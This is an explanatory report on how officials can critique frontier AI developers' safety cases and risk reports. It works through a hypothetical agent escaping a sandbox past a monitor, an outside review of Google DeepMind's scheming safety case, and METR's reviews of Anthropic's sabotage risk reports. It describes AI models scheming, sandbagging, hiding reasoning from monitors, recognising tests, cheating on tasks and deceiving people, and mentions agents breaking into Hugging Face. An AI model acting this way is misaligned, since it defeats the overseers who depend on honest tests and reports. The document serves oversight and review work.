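# How well government officials can critique AI developers' safety cases and risk estimates

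## What it takes to judge an analysis someone else wrote

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Companies that run nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms have written safety cases for decades, and a regulator has to approve the document before it grants a licence. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have begun to write them too. They also write risk reports, which set out the risks of their models and why they judge those risks acceptable. Some of these documents now go to governments.

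An official who receives a safety case or risk estimate has to decide how far to believe it. The developer who wrote it knows far more about the model than any outside reader and usually wants to go ahead. Ordering analyses from contractors or summarising them for a minister prepares an official for only part of this work. The rest is finding mistakes, and how hard they are to find depends on the kind of document and where in it they are.

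### What the documents contain and where they fail

A safety case starts with a main claim, for instance that a model will not help an amateur build a biological weapon while the developer serves it through its own website. An argument splits that claim into smaller ones that together are meant to establish it, and evidence such as test results, logs, expert opinion and records of design decisions supports the smallest claims. The case can fail in several ways. The smaller claims may all be true while the main claim is false, because nobody considered that a thief could copy the model and run it without its safeguards. The evidence may be thin or concern an older version of the model. The model's use may also change, and a case for a chat service does not cover the same model once it can run code on a company's servers.

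A real example of this splitting concerns scheming, an AI system's covert pursuit of goals its developer did not intend. In November 2026 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for such behaviour, agreed to assess four claims about OpenAI's models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces them: training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developer, strong tests do not bring out subversion, the models have not attempted it during use inside the company, and the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. If a model could tell a test from real work, it could pass every test whatever its goals, and the second claim would lose most of its value. Safety engineers call this a defeater, a specific doubt that, if true, would break a step of the case. Much of criticising a safety case is thinking up defeaters and looking for the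 author's answers to them.

A risk estimate is a stated probability or level of harm, with the reasoning and data behind it. A usable one names the harm, the period and the conditions, as in "a 1 in 1,000 chance per year, with the current safeguards running, of an incident that kills ten or more people". An input may rest on too few tests or on one person's hunch. The author may also combine sound inputs wrongly or overlook entire ways the harm could happen. Readers can't see these flaws in the final figure, so the number alone can look more reliable than the reasoning behind it.

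Companies and trade associations tend to bring a cost-benefit study when a government proposes a rule. Its author compares the rule with a baseline, meaning what would happen without it, and adds up the costs and benefits in money. One weak point is the baseline, since a firm can attribute to the rule the cost of something it would have done anyway. Another is the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which the author reduces the value of future money. A benefit of $1 billion thirty years from now is worth about $412 million today at 3% a year and about $131 million at 7%. If a rule costs $200 million today to produce that benefit, it is worth adopting at 3% but not at 7%, and a reader who skips the appendix will not learn that the result depended on the rate. Benefits that are hard to price, such as avoiding a catastrophe, may be left out of the total.

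### An invented estimate of 1 in 10,000

Suppose a developer lets an AI agent work on its internal computers and reports the yearly risk that the agent copies itself to a machine outside the company. Training should keep the agent from trying, and the developer puts the chance that it tries in a given year at 0.1. A sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, should hold it if it does; the developer gives the sandbox a 0.05 chance of failing. A monitor, a second program that reads the agent's actions and alerts staff, should catch whatever gets through, and the developer puts its chance of missing at 0.02. The report multiplies the three:

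0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000 a year.

The numbers are made up, but OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes layers of this kind, used so that if one fails, others help to prevent harm or raise the alarm.

The arithmetic is correct. It answers the question only if each figure is a conditional probability, the chance of failure given that everything before it has already failed. The 0.02 has to be the monitor's miss rate in the cases where the agent has tried to leave and has beaten the sandbox. Perhaps the developer measured it on escape attempts that staff staged inside a working sandbox. That is an easier situation. An agent able enough to find a hole in the sandbox may also be able to disguise what it does next, and the hole may lead to the very machine that stores the monitor's logs. If the monitor misses half the time in those cases, the risk becomes

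0.1 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0025, or 1 in 400 a year,

which is 25 times higher. The 2% can still be a perfectly accurate measurement of the thing the developer measured.

A reader needs only the text and a calculator to find this. They notice a multiplication, ask what the last factor is conditional on, substitute a worse value and see how much the answer changes. But they can't tell from the text whether that factor's true value is closer to one half or one fiftieth.

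The developer also needs enough tests to support the 2% figure. Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, *n* independent tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *np* ≈ 3 for small *p*. The developer therefore needs about 150 clean tests (149 by the exact formula) to support a figure of 2%. Thirty clean tests support only a figure of about 10%, which would raise the reported risk to 1 in 2,000. If the monitor missed once, the developer needs about 236 tests to support 2%.

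This rule depends on the tests being independent and representative. A hundred and fifty rewordings of one attack are closer to one test than to 150. Tests inside an intact sandbox, however many, don't measure how well the monitor works after a breakout. Five tests under those conditions would be more informative, because a monitor that misses half the time after a breakout has only a 1 in 32 chance of catching all five.

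So an official who has only the text can work out that the claim needs about 150 clean tests and check whether the developer reports that many. The official needs the test records to learn whether the tests took place, how many the developer discarded, and how alike they were. Even with both the text and the records, the official can't learn how the monitor performs against an attack that nobody at the company thought of unless someone tries one.

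Spotting two other weaknesses takes knowledge of the subject more than access to records. The first is that the 0.1 is a judgement about what the agent is inclined to do, with no count of tests to support it, whereas a count could support the 2%. The second is that the calculation covers only one route. If the agent could also persuade an employee to run its code outside the sandbox, and that route carried a risk of 1 in 1,000, the total would be about 11 times the reported figure.

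### Five levels of engagement

An official can deal with someone else's analysis at five levels. The times in the table are orders of magnitude for one long document.

| Level | What the official does | Access | Skill and time | Errors it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Pays or orders someone else to produce the analysis | A budget and a contract | Procurement, and enough of the subject to write the brief; days | Missing parts, work off the brief, an unqualified contractor |
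| Consulting | Reads and comments, with no means of checking the evidence | The text, often a draft or summary | General knowledge of the field; hours to days | Unclear wording, glaring omissions |
| Critique | Tests the analysis for errors, gaps and unsupported steps | The full text, ideally with answers to questions | Subject knowledge and statistics; days to weeks | Invalid steps, hidden assumptions, missing routes to harm |
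| Audit | Checks the analysis against the underlying records, data and systems, with a right to see them | Records, code, logs, staff | The same, plus practice in reading raw records; weeks to months | Misreported results, discarded tests, safeguards that exist only on paper |
| Re-running | Repeats the analysis from the original data or with a model of one's own | The data or the AI system, and computing power | The skills of the original authors; months | Results that do not reproduce, conclusions that hang on one modelling choice |

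Of the five, consulting is the easiest to mistake for something stronger. An official who reads a draft of the 1 in 10,000 estimate and asks for a clearer definition of "copies itself" has commented on it, and the developer can truthfully say that the government has seen the document. Critique starts when someone asks about the last factor, which nobody has done yet. A critic can do a lot with the text alone if it is complete, but almost nothing with a summary that gives only the final figure.

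Audits take a lot of work, and they are new in AI. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. As thezvi reports, they get access to model checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different points in its training), source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and some of the staff, depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo is assigning six people for four months, or two person-years of work, to assess four claims. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, including evidence behind a conclusion, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

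Limits on what assessors can see matter because awkward facts tend to be outside formal reports. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance, and that no standards for such assessments exist yet. In the invented example, the formal test report would show 150 clean tests, while a remark that the team had dropped forty others because "the setup was broken" would more likely appear in a chat channel.

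Re-running an analysis is the most thorough way to check it, but someone who repeats the calculation from the developer's data will find only mistakes in the calculation and will inherit any faults in the data. For AI models, staging new attacks on the system itself is more informative. This requires access to the system, computers to run it on, and people who could have written the original analysis.

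### The intelligent customer

British safety regulators call a buyer of expert work an "intelligent customer" if it knows enough to specify, question and reject that work. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) defines this as an organisation's capability to understand where and when it needs work, specify the work, set suitable standards, supervise the work and review the results. *Intelligent customer capability*, guidance from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), applies the idea to firms that hire a contractor for safety analyses. Such a firm must be able to make sure that the contractor is qualified and the method appropriate, ask appropriate questions, and understand the limitations of the result. *The "Intelligent Customer"*, a specialist's guide from Human Factors 101, suggests a blunter test of whether the firm could do the work itself if the contractor disappeared, and when it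 last did so.

Most of ONR's list describes commissioning, and only the review at the end is critique. An organisation can commission analyses well for years without getting any better at reviewing them. It takes skill to know which decision an analysis is for, write a clear brief, pick a competent firm and get the work on time. But the commissioner checks the delivered work against the brief, and an analysis can meet every requirement in the brief and still be wrong. Suppose an official asks for "a yearly probability, with the failure rate of each safeguard and the evidence for it". The 1 in 10,000 estimate meets that request. Its error lies in a relation between two safeguards, which the brief didn't mention because its author hadn't thought of it either. Experience does little to correct this, because commissioners may never find out that a report was wrong, though they soon notice when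 one is late.

The regulators wrote their guidance for companies that run hazardous plants. Such a company chooses the contractor, writes the brief and can withhold payment. An official who reads a developer's safety case is in a weaker position, because the official has none of this control and the developer has a stake in the answer. HSE also ties the capability to what it calls corporate memory, and so to staff turnover and succession planning, since an organisation loses the capability when the few people who have it leave. ONR accepts that contractors embedded in an organisation can act as its intelligent customer, so a government short of specialists might bring some in this way, if it can find people who do not depend on the developers for their next job.

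### From nuclear plants to AI training runs

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Before safety cases spread, companies in industries such as energy and transport showed that their systems were safe by following design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules gave companies no reason to think about the safety of the whole system. A safety case makes the company responsible for doing so. The practice has since spread to defence, health care and high-rise buildings.

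AI researchers took the idea up in 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) is one of the two papers that most later work cites. In the same year the UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research programme, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since referred to them in their safety policies. Buhl and colleagues sketched an example case for a model of that time. They set the limit of acceptable risk at 1 in 10 million a year for an event that kills 1,000 people or more. By the rule of three, supporting that figure from the record alone would take 30 million years without such an event, so any quantified case for it has to rest on a chain of factors like the one above. They avoided the chain by arguing that the model was not capable enough to do the harm. They expected that argument to stop holding as models improved, after which developers would have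 to argue that their safeguards work, using methods that nobody had yet established.

Feakins and colleagues, safety engineers at the University of York, think that AI safety cases have lost much of what made the method worth borrowing. Engineers in their field build a safety case from the first design decision to the system's retirement, whereas AI safety cases in the literature mostly rest on tests at the point of release. They write that an aircraft engine is safe to deploy because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that passing its tests is only one part of the case. They also find faults in how AI safety cases are constructed. For example, one published template attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, without arguing why the evidence is enough. They worry about "paper safety", where a document exists to confirm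 a decision already made. Advocates justify AI safety cases by pointing to nuclear power and aviation, but that justification fails if AI developers borrow the name without the techniques.

How much this should worry an official depends on how well the established techniques work. Buhl and colleagues concede that few empirical studies show that safety cases are effective in any industry, though most practitioners believe they are, so a case that departs from established practice is not necessarily worse. The point about development is harder to dismiss, because a model that can detect when it is being tested weakens any case that rests on tests alone. If a sound case has to draw on decisions made during training, an official who sees only the final results is missing much of the evidence and will have to move sooner from critiquing the text to an audit.

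OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a statement of 28 September 2026, moved the debate over safety cases to training. It came two months after the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI wrote that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards success, continues. It did not yet call for full safety cases, which it described as an "aspirational north star", and it doubted that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation. As The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and not deployment, which is nearly the opposite of the gap that Feakins and colleagues criticize. By 18 November,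 OpenAI listed safety cases among its new processes and described a safety review at each stage from research to public release.

The September guidelines also require critique within the company. According to 卜's report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a second team member must write a dissent that looks for holes in the safety case and independently estimates the risk, and the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, each of whom can veto the run, and auditors get enough access to verify it. Such a dissent would help an outside reader, who could start from the objections of someone with full access. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi welcomes the guidelines as far ahead of current practice but doubts that following every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

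Governments will have to read such documents whether or not the method matures, because laws in the EU and several American states now require developers to send them documents about risk. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework that aligns its practices with California's act and the EU's code of practice. Two years earlier, Buhl and colleagues wrote that experience in older industries shows safety cases fail without a capable reviewer, because no one challenges errors and confirmation bias. They wanted a review body with expertise in both AI and risk assessment, time to read in depth, powers to demand information, and access to the models. They thought it might have to pay above normal government salaries to recruit staff. Until the body had built that capacity, they advised decision-makers against relying heavily on safety cases, and suggested that provisional reviewers start by giving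 advice and gain the power to make decisions later.

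## An outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case from the published text

In May 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a set of tests for AI models and a safety case that used the results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. Eleven months later, in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) criticised that argument almost entirely from the published text. The reviewers came from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. They were in the position of an official who receives a developer's document without records to check it against, though they were not acting for a government.

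### The argument under review

The safety case claims that a given model in a given deployment "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", that is, even if its goals differed from those its developer intended. Two branches support the claim:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
2. The model lacks at least one of the two.

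Stealth is the ability to act against overseers' wishes without their noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running, and its ability to use that knowledge. If both branches of the argument are true, the conclusion follows, so a critic has to show that one of them is false or badly supported.

The first branch relies on an analogy with employees. Google DeepMind argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their company. If the company watches an AI at least as closely, the AI would need to be as stealthy as those people to succeed. The case cites expert consensus for situational awareness. The second branch relies on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. One stealth test requires the model to notice an opportunity for subversion, take it and remove the traces. Gemini 2.5 Pro did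 poorly enough overall for the company to call it "almost certainly incapable" of this kind of harm.

Barrett and colleagues praised the document for setting out its argument more explicitly than most public justifications for releasing a model, and for listing some of its own defeaters.

### How the six reviewers worked

Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, a total of about 78 working days, which they count as roughly four person-months. Between them they knew safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and model testing, though some had never worked on a safety case before. Google DeepMind clarified what it meant by the main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end.

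The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, had set out with John Rushby in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). It limits a safety case to five kinds of argument step, each with conditions that must hold, and calls for a systematic search for defeaters (reasons the argument could be wrong). The case is finished when no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. The reviewers combined the method with a notation called claims, arguments and evidence, which requires the author to explain why the smaller claims add up to the larger one and why each piece of evidence supports its claim.

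The work went in this order:

1. The reviewers studied the method. Each then read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts.
2. They checked its scope: which decision it supports, what harm it covers, which system, where and for how long.
3. They drew a model of the system and worked out their own risk pathways, the routes by which the AI could cause severe harm.
4. Two of them went through the argument claim by claim, each taking one branch, and then criticised each other's list of defeaters.
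5. They checked the cited literature, looked for counter-examples and weighed the test results.
6. They wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion.

The reviewers did some of this work only because the company had not supplied it. They write that if they had been able to send questions back and forth, they could have quickly rejected the case on grounds they found very early and asked for the missing material.

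### Undefined harm in an undefined place

The scope check found that the safety case never defines "severe harm". Another Google DeepMind paper describes it as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and leaves the exact threshold to society. A reviewer can't test a claim about an unspecified amount of harm, so Barrett and colleagues set their own threshold: a single incident that costs more than $1 billion, kills more than 100 people or injures thousands. They took it from an American AI law and a British security agency's scale.

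The term "internal deployment" was unclear too. It could mean use by Google DeepMind's own researchers or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and controls Android, Chrome and Search. The difference affects how much damage a single bad action could do and who would be watching. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether the safety case had helped the company decide to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or was only a research exercise.

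A public document that the review does not cite, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), partly answers the question for the next model. Published five months before the review, it repeats the argument about stealth and situational awareness and uses the same tests as "an additional way of assessing misalignment risk". Gemini 3 Pro solved three of eleven situational awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges, and Google concluded that it had not reached the critical level. The tests therefore informed a real assessment by late 2025. But Google set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk, because it considered the research too young, so no particular test result would automatically have stopped a release.

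The safety case did not include a model of the system, so the reviewers built one with eleven components, including the agent's memory, its tools, the monitors and the employee who approves its work. In their reading, the company's tests cover only one component, the language model. This matters because the other components can supply what the language model lacks. For example, a language model that could never work out which network it is on may find this in its instructions or in notes from an earlier session.

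The reviewers also asked for standard safety engineering documents, such as a hazard log and a numerical target for each hazard. None came with the paper, and the reviewers could not tell whether any existed.

Several of their own risk pathways require neither stealth nor situational awareness. One requires only that the agent can write code. In it, an engineer lets a coding agent change the settings of a live service, and a colleague approves the change because the summary is plausible and the automated checks pass. The new settings then bring down Google Cloud for hospitals and airlines under normal load.

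The paper's text keeps to "severe harm via scheming", but the main claim in its diagram has no such limit, and a reader with only the document would have to guess whether the diagram omits it by mistake. The reviewers believe Google DeepMind meant the broader claim because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. If so, this accident counts against the claim even though it involves no scheming.

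### CrowdStrike, Knight Capital and the need for stealth

The first branch depends on the premise that "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". The diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence for this premise. Barrett and colleagues looked for these in the paper and found a short paragraph with the analogy to employees.

They then looked for cases in which someone under ordinary oversight had done severe harm, and chose two, neither of which involved anyone at the company hiding anything. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. The reviewers cite an estimated loss of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than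 $460 million.

If severe harm starts at $1 billion, the reviewers' own threshold, the CrowdStrike outage refutes the premise as worded, but Knight Capital's loss is less than half that amount and does not. If the standard is significant harm to humanity, even the CrowdStrike outage may fall short. The safety case is therefore harder to refute, as well as to support, because it doesn't define severe harm.

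The safety case also depends on a narrower claim than the premise, that a model trying to do harm would have to be extremely stealthy. Accidents are only indirect evidence about this claim. They show that a ruinous change can look routine to the people who approve it, which suggests that a saboteur may need only enough concealment to make a bug look like an honest mistake. But companies make vast numbers of changes and very few end in disaster, so ordinary controls could still stop most deliberate attempts. The CrowdStrike and Knight Capital incidents therefore weaken the first branch without refuting it. The reviewers conclude about the same, saying that the incidents cast doubt on the premise and weaken the inference to top human-level stealth.

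The reviewers mention a better example alongside the two accidents, in half a sentence of an appendix, but do not develop it. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion, far more than $1 billion, through the trades of Jérôme Kerviel, a junior trader who had covered his positions with fictitious deals. He concealed his positions deliberately, though he did not intend the loss. A defender of the safety case could reply that Kerviel was exceptionally good at hiding things. The dispute would then be about what "top human-level" means, another term the safety case does not define.

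The claim that severe harm requires situational awareness also had thin support, since the "expert consensus" behind it consisted of two sources. One of them, by Ngo and colleagues, also describes failures that require no situational awareness, such as a model that learns to collect its training reward without doing the task. The reviewers found this by reading the cited papers, which any official with a few days could do.

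### Eleven tests that amount to about three

In nine of the eleven situational awareness tests, the model has to realise that it cannot finish its task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests. They thought two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported the company's claim. In another stealth test, the models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time, which the reviewers consider weak evidence against the claim.

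They reached these judgements while weighing the evidence with confirmation theory. For a claim C and evidence E, the method measures how much more likely E would be if C were true than if it were false, using the ratio P(E | C) / P(E | not C). Suppose each failed test is twice as likely if the model lacks situational awareness as if it has it. Eleven independent failures would then multiply the odds of the claim by 2¹¹, or 2,048, while three would multiply them by 8.

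Barrett and colleagues used verbal grades instead of publishing such figures, because the inputs would have been subjective and the tests overlap. They graded the results as moderate support for the claim that the model fails these particular tasks, and weak support for the claim that it lacks the abilities that matter in deployment. This is the only step whose outputs they describe as "not directly useful", and they recommend it only if time permits. Two of them did have to examine every test closely for the exercise, and their write-up of it includes the finding about the nine tests. An office short of time could count the distinct tests and skip the grading.

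The first counter-case extends the criticism of the tests by arguing that a model might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Google DeepMind lists this as a possible defeater but gives no argument for ruling it out. The reviewers add that systems capable of severe harm typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion. By the rule of three, that would take three billion tests without a failure, so testing alone can't show it. The second counter-case criticizes the reliance on human oversight because AI agents work faster than people and produce more than anyone can review. The third argues that test scores are not enough without evidence about how the company controls changes, trains its safety staff and protects its testing software from the model under test.

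### What the first reading had already found

At the end of the review, the reviewers went back to the doubts they had written down at the start. Together, the six lists already contained many of the points that the structured review later developed. Every reviewer could see from the first reading that the safety case was incomplete. How much each person spotted "was clearly correlated" with experience of AI, model testing and safety engineering.

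The reviewers then did six weeks of structured work, which produced 20 labelled defeaters. They mark ten of these as already noted by Google DeepMind, but object that the company neither estimated the risk those ten leave nor said why that risk is acceptable. Some of the more specific findings, such as the selective citation of Ngo and colleagues and the overlap between the tests, probably needed this slower work, though the reviewers do not publish their first lists for comparison.

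The reviewers never developed four significant points from their first reading. One was that a model doesn't need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively, which bears directly on the first branch. Another was that the safety case is presented as an argument from inability but relies on human oversight, which would make it partly an argument about control and require the company to show that the oversight works. The other two were that the case covers whether the model can scheme but not whether it tends to, and that it treats scheming as something a model either can or cannot do. The reviewers say more time would have helped. A procedure with set steps may also draw attention to whatever fits those steps.

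### The reviewers' stake and the company's silence

Bloomfield co-wrote both Assurance 2.0 and the guidance on claims, arguments and evidence, and the review credits him and Stephen Barrett with its methodology. The review concludes that the method let the team find important problems. No second team worked without the method, so readers can't tell how much of this six capable people would have noticed anyway. In August, Barrett, Bloomfield and four new co-authors published a sequel, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026). It also builds on Assurance 2.0 and reports that their approach worked, this time on an imaginary robotics company that inherits Google DeepMind's safety case.

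The stake affects some findings more than others. "Lack of CAE compliance" is a fault under rules that Bloomfield helped to write. For example, those rules discourage either-or arguments, so the reviewers object to the "or" in the second branch and want the company to show that the model lacks both abilities. But if severe harm requires both, showing that the model lacks one is enough. The reviewers give two examples, a stealthy model that gets its information from its instructions and an aware one that talks employees into relaxing controls, but these are objections to the first branch. Leaving the harm undefined and using nine similar tests are faults under any method.

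Google DeepMind does not appear to have replied in public. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated ten days before the preprint, covers some of the same issues. It introduces a tracked capability level for stealth and situational awareness, and requires an assessment of the remaining risk before "high-risk internal deployment" once a model reaches that level. The vagueness remains, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, which calls the definition of the new level "notably vague" and says it is unclear which tests would decide whether a model has reached it. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, by Shah and Farquhar (2026), describes how their safety team at Google DeepMind uses the stealth and awareness tests, but does not mention the review.

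### What the text could not settle, and the cost for a government office

The reviewers could show from the text that the company had not established its conclusion, but they could not show that the conclusion was false, and they say the counter-cases do not attempt to. Whether Google's oversight would stop a harmful change depends on who reviews the model's work, how much of it they read and what they have missed before. Those records are inside the company, as is the hazard analysis, if one exists. Sandbagging is even harder to assess, because a reader can't tell from test scores whether a model was unable to do a task or failed it deliberately.

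Google DeepMind had made the tests public, but the review reports no attempt to run them. Running them might have shown whether better instructions or tools raise the scores.

An office that received three such documents a month and reviewed each the same way would need 12 full-time reviewers, who could give each document one round of comments and no follow-up. At three months per review, the office would have nine reviews open at any time. Google DeepMind expected its case to hold for immediate successor models within four months, so if a review started on publication day, its findings would apply to a current model for one month after it finished.

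Officials could save staff time by starting with the first reading. If two experienced people each spent three days on a document, three documents a month would take 18 working days in total, about one full-time post. They could return any case that does not define its harm, its system or its setting. The staff would need the right experience, since the less experienced reviewers spotted less. The developer would also have to be required to answer. This only postpones the longer review, because a developer who fills in the definitions will send back a document that needs it.

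## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports with private evidence

The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case had only the published text, so they could not settle questions that depended on the company's records. By contrast, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has three times shown METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) confidential material, including some of its records, and let it publish a critique, in October 2025, March 2026 and May 2026. METR is an American non-profit that tests AI models. It has no legal powers and is not part of any government. Its three reviews are the fullest public record of what critique with access to a developer's private evidence involves.

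### The pilot report on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic wrote its first report of this kind as practice for obligations it expected under its own safety policy. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of "misaligned autonomous actions" that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic calls this sabotage risk. The report goes through nine pathways, such as a model poisoning its successor's training data or copying itself out of the company. It also makes three general claims about Claude Opus 4:

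1. The model is unreliable at highly complex tasks.
2. On complex tasks it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

METR began its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) on 20 August and took about ten weeks to complete it. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal team, raw samples from its tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence it had used to conclude that the model was below one of its capability thresholds. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of ten assumptions that METR's judgement would depend on. One was that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability. Anthropic answered every item, but the answers are confidential.

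METR wanted to check those answers against the accounts of employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system and let METR contact them and other staff privately. METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. That person's account did not differ substantially from the company's answers, but one interview is a weak check on ten answers.

METR achieved more with its written questions. Opus 4 writes out its reasoning, called the chain of thought, before it answers, and monitors read it for signs of bad intent. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to leave it out and act on it anyway. Anthropic indicated in the checklist that there had been negligible pressure of this kind. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.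 METR could not have found this by reading more closely, because Anthropic's first answer was wrong.

The final review lists three significant disagreements and nine minor ones, down from six and seventeen in an earlier version. METR calls an issue "significant" if it adds meaningful uncertainty about a claim without overturning the report's main conclusion. An issue is "critical" if it would make METR disagree with that conclusion, and METR has not used that grade in any of the three reviews.

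Two of the significant disagreements come from the same gap in the second claim, which covers only complex tasks. Anthropic argued that a model would have to plan how to hide its motives, and that the planning would show in its written reasoning. METR replied that keeping quiet about a bad goal might be a habit the model picked up in training, without planning. Recognising a test might be just as easy. A misaligned model could therefore show no sign of misalignment in its reasoning or in tests of its conduct. The third disagreement concerned sabotage of safety research and poisoning of training data. Anthropic had not explained how it decided that these would take complicated actions, and at a company with weak precautions a simple action might be enough.

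Some of METR's minor points are good examples of ordinary critique. Anthropic argued that a model would gain little by pretending to be weak, since staff give weak models fewer opportunities. METR answered that a model might pretend to be weak anyway, to avoid attention while it waited for a better chance. Anthropic also cited trials in which auditors found flaws that colleagues had deliberately trained into a model. METR thought those flaws were so broad and easy to trigger that the trials showed little about whether auditors would find rare or subtle ones.

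METR nonetheless agreed with the conclusion and thought the evidence in the published report was rigorous enough to support it. METR called the risk "low" in its summary and "very low" in its detailed assessment, but gave no number for either.

### Four tests for redactions

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the passages it planned to remove. METR judged them by four tests, which it used again for the next report:

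1. **Scope:** what kind of material did the developer remove, and how much?
2. **Justification:** does the reviewer accept the reasons that the developer gives in public?
3. **Balance:** do the deletions strike a reasonable balance between the developer's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
4. **Materiality:** does any of the removed text matter to the reviewer's disagreements with the report?

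Anthropic (2025) said it deleted text that would increase the risk of misuse or would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. METR accepted both reasons. The deletions were small and concerned technical matters such as how Anthropic filters training data. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked each deletion where it occurred, so readers could trust that the rest of the text was intact.

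Only one group of deletions mattered to METR's assessment. Anthropic had removed details of how far Opus 4 differed from an earlier model and from its update, Opus 4.1. METR needed these details to judge the first claim and to decide whether the report also covered the update. METR recommended a public summary, and Anthropic added a statement that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), with some details about Opus 4.1. METR could not verify the estimate.

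For an official who can read only the public version, materiality is the most useful of the four tests, because a reader can't tell from a blank whether the missing words matter. But the tests apply only to text that the developer wrote and then removed. METR did not assess whether the report should have included the answers it later received in private correspondence, some of which changed its mind.

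### Claude Opus 4.6 in two versions

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, a later model, reached the same conclusion, a very low but not negligible risk. It rested on four claims:

1. Anthropic's usual training is relatively unlikely to give a model dangerous, coherent goals.
2. An assessment of the model's conduct found no evidence of such goals.
3. The model is very unlikely to be able to hide them from that assessment.
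4. Its limited abilities, together with security and monitoring, make ambitious harm very difficult.

METR received the report on 11 February 2026, including five passages that the public version leaves out. It also saw a draft of the internal team's review and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) raises two major objections.

The first is that the assessment of the model's conduct may not have been sensitive enough. Models can probably recognise artificial scenarios, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how that affected their behaviour. Opus 4.6 had also misbehaved elsewhere. METR found 19 runs in which it cheated on METR's own tasks, compared with 5 for its predecessor, though METR had not checked the two models in the same way. Another group had seen it deceive others in a simulated vending business. If Anthropic's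 assessment missed some of this behaviour, it may also have missed more serious misconduct. METR marked itself "uncertain" about the third claim and at least mostly accepted the other three.

The second objection concerns Anthropic's evidence about the limits of the model's abilities, which was mainly a survey of 16 employees. METR did not expect the survey to catch new abilities reliably. Anthropic had also made few falsifiable predictions about long tasks.

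METR still agreed with the conclusion, but said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An official deciding before a release does not have that evidence.

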